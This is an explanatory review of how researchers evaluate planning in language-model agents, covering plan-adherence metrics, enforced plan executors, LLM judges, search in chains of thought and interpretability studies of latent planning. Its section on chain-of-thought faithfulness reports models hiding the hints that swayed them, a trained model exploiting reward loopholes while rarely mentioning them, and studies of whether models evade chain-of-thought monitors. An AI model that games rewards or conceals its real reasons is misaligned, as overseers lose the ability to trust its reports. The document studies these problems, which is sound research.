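A test of order counts every departure from the plan as a failure, even when the departure is good replanning. Someone who plans to fetch a mug from the countertop and passes one on the table should take that one. Liu and colleagues found that some agents adapted in this way. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, and its strategy seemed to depend on how hard the problem was.

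The objection is strongest for sequential plans because, unlike fixed plans, they let the agent revise the remaining steps. DeepSeek-V4 chose a sequential plan for at least 107 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks in each round of tests, but the program still compared the model's actions with the original steps. Some of the model's failures may therefore have been revisions that the plan allowed.

Oota and colleagues therefore separate order from two other properties, which they take from earlier work on judging traces:

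| Property | Question | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Was the plan a good one when the agent wrote it? | The goal, the tools and the plan, without the run |
| Adherence | Did the agent complete the steps of its plan? | The plan and the run, using the new plan if the agent explicitly revised it |
| Order | Did the agent carry out the steps in their declared order? | The original plan and the actions |

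The flight agent planned to read the fare rules, find flights, change the booking and check it. The quality of this plan is fairly good, although it doesn't mention comparing the total with the $100 limit. Adherence is three steps out of four, because the agent took the first three in order but never checked the price. Whether the whole run passes depends on whether the program requires an action for "check it" or leaves that step out because it counts as thinking.

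An agent can do well on one of these properties but poorly on another, or on the task itself. When the harness enforced DeepSeek's plans in ALFWorld, the agent completed 100% of the steps in sequential plans but succeeded at 63.3% of the tasks. With hierarchical plans, it completed 81% of the steps and succeeded at 84.0% of the tasks. The 100% figure is less impressive than it sounds because an agent can complete its remaining steps more easily if it can rewrite them.

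The judged quality of a plan was also a poor predictor of whether the agent would succeed. Across tasks in ALFWorld, the correlation between the two was never stronger than 0.181. However, most of the average quality scores were above 2.4 out of 3, which left little variation that could have predicted success.

### What enforcing a plan adds

To enforce a plan, Oota and colleagues built a separate executor for each of the four kinds, so that the plan determined the order of the agent's work instead of just sitting in its prompt. These are DeepSeek-V4's success rates:

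| | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No written plan | 44.0% | 38.4% | 45.5% | 5.8% |
| Plan in the prompt | 48.0% | 36.0% | 47.2% | 3.8% |
| Enforced, model chooses the kind | 72.1% | 41.5% | 46.0% | 5.1% |
| Enforced, best kind for the benchmark | 91.8% | 44.2% | 58.0% | 5.7% |

The most striking result is the rise in the ALFWorld score from 48.0% to 91.8%. But the higher figure comes from the search executor, which tried about 3.3 candidate plans per task and had a language model pick the best run. It also reset the simulated house before each plan, which isn't possible with a real kitchen or airline booking.

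Extra attempts don't explain the whole gain. Three ordinary ReAct runs with the same judge reached 52.6%, and a perfect judge would have raised that only to 60.0%. The hierarchical executor reached 84.0% in a single run.

It is less clear that the gain comes from following the plan. The fixed-plan executor follows the plan most strictly, because it allows no revision, but it helped least. With it, DeepSeek scored 55.6% and Qwen3.6 scored 55.0%, compared with 54.0% for Qwen3.6 when the plan was only in the prompt. The executors also divide the work among model calls differently, and I suspect this matters more than how strictly they follow the plan.

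A developer also wouldn't know in advance which kind of plan works best. When DeepSeek chose the kind of plan itself, it still did much better in ALFWorld than with the plan in its prompt, but slightly worse on WebArena. None of the models matched plans to tasks detectably better than a random shuffle of its own choices would have.

The first two rows of the table bear on whether the agent in the flight run would have acted differently without its plan. Writing a plan first changed DeepSeek's success rate by at most four percentage points, and the rate fell in two of the four benchmarks. The plan may still have changed the agent's actions, but it evidently didn't help much. SWE-agent's plan did help, perhaps because its developers based it on long experience of how people fix bugs, while DeepSeek had to invent a plan for each task.

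### How well judges of plans match people

No simple rule can decide whether a plan is good, so researchers usually ask a language model to grade it. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), where GPA stands for goal, plan and action, uses a separate judge for each of several properties. One judge grades the quality of the plan and another grades how closely the agent followed it, so an agent can score high on adherence even if its plan could not have worked.

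Whether an agent followed its plan appears to be easier to judge than whether the plan was good. On traces from a research agent, with the two middle grades of a four-point scale merged, the judge of plan adherence gave the same grade as human graders 86.4% of the time, and the judge of plan quality did so 69.5% of the time. The quality judge was also less consistent over five repetitions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.628, compared with 0.827 for the adherence judge.

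Both judges raised many apparent false alarms, flagging errors that experts hadn't marked. Experts had marked 14 plan-quality errors in the 59 test traces. The plan-quality judge found ten of them and flagged about 17 others. The adherence judge found 58 of the 65 marked adherence errors and flagged about 53 others. Jia and colleagues noticed that some of these extra flags were real errors the experts had missed, so the true false-alarm rate is probably lower, though they don't say by how much.

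Plans could be graded in only one of the study's three datasets, because the agents in the other two didn't write a visible plan. Those agents may well have planned in some other way.

Sun and colleagues, whose Agent Planning Benchmark grades whole plans and next steps, report a closer match. When their main judge, Gemini 3 Pro, could consult a reference answer, it agreed with people on whether an answer was correct for 92.2% of 720 answers. Without a reference answer, agreement fell to 80.8%. Developers grading an agent's plans on new tasks won't usually have reference answers, so the lower figure is more relevant to them.

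The judge mostly accepted good plans that differed from its reference answer, agreeing with people on 92.6% of 54 answers that were correct but took another route. The choice of judge also matters, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on only 78.6% of the same 720 answers, mainly because it accepted too many bad ones.

Plans that get better grades don't necessarily produce much better results. In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote plans for customer-service tasks and revised them after a critique. The benchmark graded 35.0% of the original plans and 65.5% of the revised ones as correct, but the agent's average reward when it carried them out rose only from 0.56 to 0.63. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the critiques and is also the benchmark's main judge, so part of the rise in grades may reflect a closer fit to that judge's criteria. The critic could also see the correct actions or outcomes, although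 it was told not to reveal them.

### Branching, scoring and backtracking

A plan is a single path, but an agent that explores alternatives has to consider several. One way to ensure this is to build the search into the harness, as in *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023). The model proposes several next steps, scores how promising each one is, and continues from the best. If a path fails, the harness can return to an earlier point and try another.

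Their best-known test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the player could start with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. After each step, the model assessed whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, and the harness kept the five most promising positions. GPT-4 solved 74% of the games this way, compared with 4% using an ordinary chain of thought.

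That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the search used far more computation. When Yao, Yu and colleagues sampled 100 chains of thought per game and counted a success if any of them was right, GPT-4 solved 49% of the games. A user could easily pick out a correct chain in this game by checking the arithmetic.

The search in this game advanced all its positions together and never went back, so the 74% also isn't evidence that backtracking helps. That evidence comes from small crosswords, where the harness abandoned a path if the model rated any remaining clue as now impossible to fill. GPT-4 got 60% of the words right with backtracking and 20% without it.

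These results are from 2023 and apply to puzzles where a model can rate fairly accurately how promising a partial answer is. In the validated planning tests described earlier, the method mostly lowered success rates.

### Text that only sounds like search

Newer models write long chains of thought in which they seem to search through alternatives. Some researchers count phrases such as "wait" or "let me try another approach" as signs of exploration. But a model can write such a phrase and then repeat its previous approach, or switch to a new one without announcing it.

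A passage counts as search only if the model considers alternatives that differ and keeps or rejects them because of what it found. In the Game of 24, a model given 4, 9, 10 and 13 backtracks if it tries 13 + 9, finds that 4, 10 and 22 can't make 24, and goes back to the original four numbers. Writing "wait" and then continuing with 4, 10 and 22 doesn't count as backtracking.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) looked for behaviours instead of single words in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They used Countdown, a similar game with a different target each time, and had a language model label four behaviours in the text:

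- **Verification** is checking a result, for example noticing that a sum misses the target.
- **Backtracking** is abandoning an approach that has failed.
- **Setting subgoals** is aiming for a useful intermediate number first.
- **Backward chaining** is starting from the target, for example reasoning that 24 is 6 × 4 and then looking for a way to make 4.

The researchers trained two small models by rewarding correct answers. Qwen2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Qwen already showed some of these behaviours before the training, while Llama rarely did. When the researchers trained Llama on examples of the behaviours before rewarding correct answers, it improved about as much as Qwen.

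Examples with the right behaviours but wrong answers worked about as well as examples with correct answers, while meaningless text of similar length didn't help. This is good evidence that the behaviours help a model learn, but weaker evidence that every passage labelled "backtracking" is a real change of course, because the labels come from a model that read only the text.

In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) wrote that a thorough search must make only valid moves from positions it has reached, arrive at a solution and avoid positions that don't contribute to it. They found that reasoning models often broke these requirements by making invalid moves, revisiting positions or drawing conclusions their own steps didn't support.

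A wandering search can look competent on small problems because they offer few chances to miss the right branch. A model that overlooks the right branch 10% of the time and never returns to it would solve 59% of problems with five choices in a row, but only 12% of problems with 20. A test with only small problems could therefore fail to distinguish wandering from systematic search.

### Counting what the agent tries

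Agents leave better evidence of exploration than models that only write, because their traces record actions. Oota and colleagues collected search plans, including one for heating a tomato and throwing it away. In the plan's first path, the tomato was in the fridge, and in the second it was on the countertop. The agent went to the fridge, opened it, then went to the countertop and took a tomato. We can see from these actions, without reading the agent's thoughts, that it tried one path and then switched to the other.

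The rest of that trace shows why counting actions isn't enough either. The agent spent most of its remaining moves opening, closing and using the microwave, and after 20 actions it still hadn't gone to the garbage can. Counting those actions would make this look like a lot of exploration. Liu and colleagues offer one way to tell exploration from repetition. They turn each run into a graph with one node for each distinct action, and count nodes and loops separately. More nodes mean that the agent tried more things, and more loops mean that it returned to earlier ones. But a loop can be good practice, as when an agent edits code, runs a test and edits the code again.

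An experimenter can also force the agent to look for an alternative. Sun and colleagues did this in 300 cases by replacing a tool's result with an error and adding a substitute tool under a different name. They then labelled the agent's next action:

| Next action | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the substitute | 78.0% | 42.3% | 44.3% |
| Uses another tool | 18.3% | 46.3% | 28.3% |
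| Tries the broken tool again | 0.7% | 6.3% | 24.3% |

Sun and colleagues treat the substitute as the best choice, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash look equally weak at choosing it. They also instruct their judge to accept another tool if it could reasonably solve the task. Counting both, GPT-4o found an alternative in 88.6% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 72.6%. GPT-4o tries other tools but often overlooks the obvious replacement, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tends to repeat what has just failed.

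This test covers only one step, so it doesn't show whether an agent would abandon a poor alternative later or remember which tools it had already tried. In a longer test, a tool could break several steps before the agent discovers the problem, so that the agent has to return to an earlier decision.

### Whether the written reasoning determined the answer

Labels on an agent's actions are more reliable than labels on its thoughts. If a trace records a call to the booking system, the agent made that call. But an agent can write "I chose this flight because it was cheaper" when something else determined its choice. A chain of thought is called faithful if it reports what determined the answer.

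In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' chains of thought mention what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. In another experiment, they trained a model in six environments that each had a loophole for earning rewards. The model learned to exploit the loopholes on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

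Someone labelling these traces would have found sensible-looking reasoning about the question and no sign of the hint or loophole. Any verification or backtracking in the text could still have been real, but it may not have determined the answer.

Planted hints are unusual, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same problem in ordinary questions. Models were asked whether X is greater than Y and, separately, whether Y is greater than X. Some systematically answered yes to both or no to both and gave a plausible argument each time, which suggests that the answer came first and the argument was fitted to it. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. Together with the results on hints, this shows that the same model can look very faithful in one test and unfaithful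 in another.

The main reply is that these tasks didn't require the model to write out its reasoning. A model can adopt a professor's answer without working anything out, so its written reasoning can be about something else. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) made the hints harder to use, so that the model had to do some working to benefit from them. The models then had to show that working in their chains of thought, where a reader could find it. METR (2025) got similar results in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*.

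I find this reply convincing for tasks that a model can't do without writing. Those tasks vary by model and will change as models learn to do more without written steps. The simplest test is to have the model answer with and without a chain of thought. If it does equally well without one, the text is poor evidence of how it reached the answer.

In the flight task, any current model can add $40 and $70 without writing out the sum. The agent may therefore take the fee into account without mentioning it in its thoughts, and a fee it does mention may have made no difference. A tester could change the fee in the written thought from $40 to $20, let the agent continue from there, and see whether it books a different flight. If it books the same one, the sentence about the fee probably didn't decide the booking.

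## Looking for planning inside the model

Editing an agent's written reasoning shows whether that text affected its choice, but a model can also prepare for a later word or action without writing about it. Researchers look for this preparation in the numbers that make up the model's hidden states.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known example. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. This suggests that Claude selected possible rhymes in advance, rather than writing word by word and finding a rhyme only at the end. When the researchers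 suppressed the "rabbit" representation at the line break, Claude instead wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit".

### Reading and changing a model's activity

A language model processes each token through a series of layers, each of which computes a new hidden state for that token. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens.

Single numbers in a hidden state rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers read them together. They can train a probe to predict something from the whole hidden state, such as the word that will end the line, or break the activity into features, most of which are inactive at any moment. Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network with 30 million features to imitate part of Claude. They labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, so a "rabbit" feature responds to the word "rabbit".

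To test whether a model's internal activity affects its output, researchers change the activity and let the model continue. They can strengthen or weaken a feature (steering) or copy a hidden state from one run into another (activation patching). If the output changes as predicted, the activity probably helped produce the original output.

Lindsey and colleagues steered the original Claude model because their imitation of it was imperfect. When they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added "green", the last word changed only if they did so at the line break. They also added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases.

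The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned, or the features may not have captured its plan. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their published examples are a selection of successes.

### Why finding a future word is not enough

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that many earlier studies used the word "planning" too loosely. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict later numbers from the model's hidden states, even though the model only has to add 2 each time.

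Even a representation that causes a later word may not be a plan. A model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the representation doesn't affect the word leading up to "Austin".

They therefore set two conditions for an internal representation of a later word to count as a plan:

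- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write that word at least two tokens later.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

In the carrot couplet, the "rabbit" features meet the first condition because suppressing them changed the last word. They meet the second because they activated features for comparisons, which led Claude to write "like". Suppressing the "rabbit" features also removed the comparison from the line.

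A model can meet the first condition without clearly meeting the second. When Lindsey and colleagues added "green" to a poem about a bot, Claude continued, "who tried to be helpful and green." The line ends with the added word, but the earlier words don't lead up to it.

### The effect of size

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest tasks required the model to choose a short word that depends on a later one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The other tasks involved choosing "is" or "are" before a number, and "el" or "la" before a Spanish noun.

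All five models usually wrote "a" when it was correct, but "a" is also the more common word, and the two smallest models always chose it. Accuracy on "an" rose with size, and only the largest model got more than 80% of these cases right. Some of the smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so their errors didn't always come from a lack of knowledge.

The models had "accountant" features that were active before they wrote "a" or "an". Switching these features off made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right. Making them five times as strong in cases the model had got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These changes had almost no effect on "a", which the models write by default.

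Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly or through other features. Strengthening it had a much weaker effect on "an" when they held the model's other features fixed, so the "accountant" feature works partly by activating other features that promote "an". The results were similar for "is" and "are" but weaker for the Spanish articles.

Couplets require planning over a longer distance, and the evidence there was mostly negative. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

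To test for backward planning, researchers removed the last word of each second line and had the models fill it in while being steered towards the new rhyme. The models found the new rhyme about as often after their original lines as after the lines they had written under steering. Steering had changed the earlier words, but the changes didn't prepare for the new rhyme. The models seemed to look back for the rhyme's sound only near the end of the line. The largest model sometimes prepared for a short phrase such as "in the night".

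Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a much more positive conclusion and reported planning in all 23 open models they tested, the smallest with 1 billion parameters. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then let the model fill in that word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. When they had steered the model towards another rhyme while it wrote the line, the word it filled in tended to fit that rhyme instead.

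The topic of the poem could explain part of this result. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, so the second line may lead to "light" even if the model never planned a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's test is less open to this objection because it compares two continuations of the same first line under the same steering, but that steering could hide small differences between the lines. Both studies found that a representation of the rhyme affects the last word, but their results differ on how much it shapes the words before it.

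### A procedure that can find improvisation

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, wanted a definition that could fail. Their procedure has three main steps:

1. Find the features that help to produce the model's next token.
2. Keep those that also promote a token the model writes later.
3. Suppress these features at an early point and let the model write the rest again.

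The model counts as planning if suppressing the features changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the later token, and makes the later token disappear. If the features matter only immediately before the later token, the model counts as improvising. A third label, "can't say", covers cases where the later token was already in the prompt or where suppression produced nonsense.

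Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, continued the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features passed the test. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, where they apparently combined clues from the sound of "grab it" and the idea of having to do something. Gemma therefore seems to have completed the same task as Claude by improvising, so a good rhyme is not evidence of planning. However, this result comes from only one couplet, and the procedure can miss a plan if no available feature represents it.

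The researchers also examined 60 short Python tasks that Gemma had solved. The procedure found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and gave neither label to the other 36. An earlier version of the model, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, this version was working towards both a correct formula and a wrong one with a minus sign, and it wrote the wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula.

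At least one of the planning labels looks doubtful. The task was to compute tetrahedral numbers, and the supposed plan was to write the "2" in n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Nainani and colleagues trace this plan back to the word "find", near the start of the prompt. The model reads from left to right, so at that point it apparently hadn't read what it was supposed to find. The feature may well have affected the answer, but it can't have been a plan for a formula that the model had no reason to use yet.

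Their definition is also looser than Hanna and Ameisen's in that, although it requires a token in between to change, it does not require the original token to have prepared for the later one.

### Where the rhyme information sits

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probes and patching on 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the first word of the second line. This suggested that the models had prepared a rhyme before starting that line.

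They then tested whether the models used the information at the line break. In one example, the first line ended in "fright" in one run and "fear" in another. They copied a hidden state from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, and the model completed the couplet with "someone would appear." These are the shares of second lines that took the other run's rhyme when they copied the hidden states from every layer:

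| Model | Copied at the last word of the first line | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B clearly used the rhyme information at the line break. Five attention heads carried most of that information from the last word of the first line to the line break. The other models got the rhyme directly from that last word, even when a probe could also detect it at the line break. Each percentage comes from 100 samples but only five pairs of prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is very large.

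This is strong evidence that information can be readable at a place where the model doesn't use it, but it doesn't show that the other models fail to plan. A model could look back at "fright" throughout the second line and choose each word to suit the rhyme, or it could look back only at the end. Ma and Rui measured whether the final rhyme changed, which tests forward but not backward planning.

### Internal plans and valid plans

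The definition of a valid plan in automated planning concerns only the sequence of actions, while Hanna and Ameisen's definition concerns how the model produces its words. A model can meet either definition without meeting the other.

In the Paris-to-London delivery, a model could write a valid plan without representing unloading when it wrote the first action. It could choose to load because the package is beside the truck, drive because the package is loaded, and unload because the truck has arrived. Conversely, the Gemma model that worked towards a minus sign met Nainani and colleagues' internal definition of planning but wrote an incorrect program.

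Some valid plans are better evidence of looking ahead than others. In Sokoban, pushing a box into the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, so a model that chooses each move by its immediate effect will often fail. But a model that solves such a puzzle may have looked ahead in its written chain of thought rather than in its hidden states.

### From one line to hundreds of steps

In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break. A single action by an agent can be longer than that, and a run can include hundreds of actions.

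Models also can't easily carry an unwritten plan that far. Each time a hidden state passes information to a later token, the information has to move up at least one layer. In a model with 64 layers, a goal that first appears at layer 40 could be passed along for at most 24 tokens. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers, keeps to a goal for longer.

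In one experiment, researchers gave a model lists of two to four programming subtasks. Three tokens before the model began writing the next subtask, they could identify it from a selected group of attention heads about 90% of the time. When they changed what these heads read in the task list, the model switched to the new subtask about 94% of the time. This suggests that the model kept rereading its instructions and comparing them with what it had written so far. The experiment only shows how a model follows a plan, since the prompt supplied the list and the model didn't have to make one.

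An agent could keep working toward its goal in the same way for hundreds of steps, as long as the goal and a record of its progress remain in its context. If the harness removes the goal when it shortens the conversation, the model may have no copy of it to reread.

Two other studies suggest that models can plan only a short way ahead without writing. In *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026), models had to choose the first step on a path through a graph without writing any reasoning. Fine-tuned GPT-4o could plan up to five steps ahead and GPT-5.4 up to seven, while models trained to write out their search reached 20. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on models' chains of thought. When a model had to decide whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times, the probes could detect the answer only after the model had finished counting.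 Models probably have to write out most of their long-range planning, at least on tasks like these, which makes their chains of thought more useful as evidence.

Researchers have begun to study models' hidden states during agent runs. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, trained probes to predict which of an agent's options was better. In a small grid world, the probe identified the better move while the agent chose a worse one in 34–58% of states, depending on the model. On WebShop the range was 40–44%. Steering along the probe's direction had little consistent effect. Changing the hidden states based on how they normally vary with an action's value instead improved results for all three models in both environments.

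Real websites make such experiments much harder. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a web agent that often tried to use buttons or search boxes that weren't on the page. A probe could partly predict these errors before the agent wrote anything (AUROC 0.80), and steering corrected 85% of them while disrupting 7% of valid actions. But a small change in how the prompt listed the available actions removed much of the benefit.

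Patching also works best when two runs differ in only one respect, as with "fright" and "fear". Once two web agents take different actions, they see different pages and build up different histories, so their hidden states are no longer comparable. The couplet results give researchers a definition of planning and a way to test for it, but they can't show how often agents plan over a whole run.

In the flight task, a tester could look for a representation of the later price comparison when the agent opens the fare rules. If suppressing that representation made the agent skip the rules, that would be evidence of backward planning. If the agent still opened the rules, it might do so before every booking change, whether or not it was going to compare prices.
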